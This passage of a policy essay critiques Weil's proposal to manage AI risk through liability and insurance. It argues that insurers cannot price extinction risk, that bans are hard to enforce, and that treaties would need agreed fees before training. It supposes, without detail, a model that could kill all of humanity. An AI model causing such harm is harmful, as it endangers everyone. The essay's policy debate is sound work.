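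Weil distrusts a government's yes-or-no decision and would rather leave the judgement to insurers. This works only for losses that insurers can cover. For a model that might cause extinction, an insurer's willingness to sell coverage reveals little about the risk, and the government would have to make the judgement that Weil wanted to leave to insurers.

He also concedes that a model everyone believes is safe could still kill all of humanity, and that only an outright ban on certain systems would prevent this. He thinks such a ban would be extraordinarily hard to enforce worldwide. In *The limits of liability*, Weil raises a milder version of the same problem for his own approach, which is that strict rules in one country could push developers to another, where victims might struggle to collect compensation. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Such treaties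 would help victims only when someone could pay for the damage. To reduce the risk of extinction, countries would have to agree on the fees or limits that apply before training begins, because a model trained in the most permissive country could kill people in all the others.
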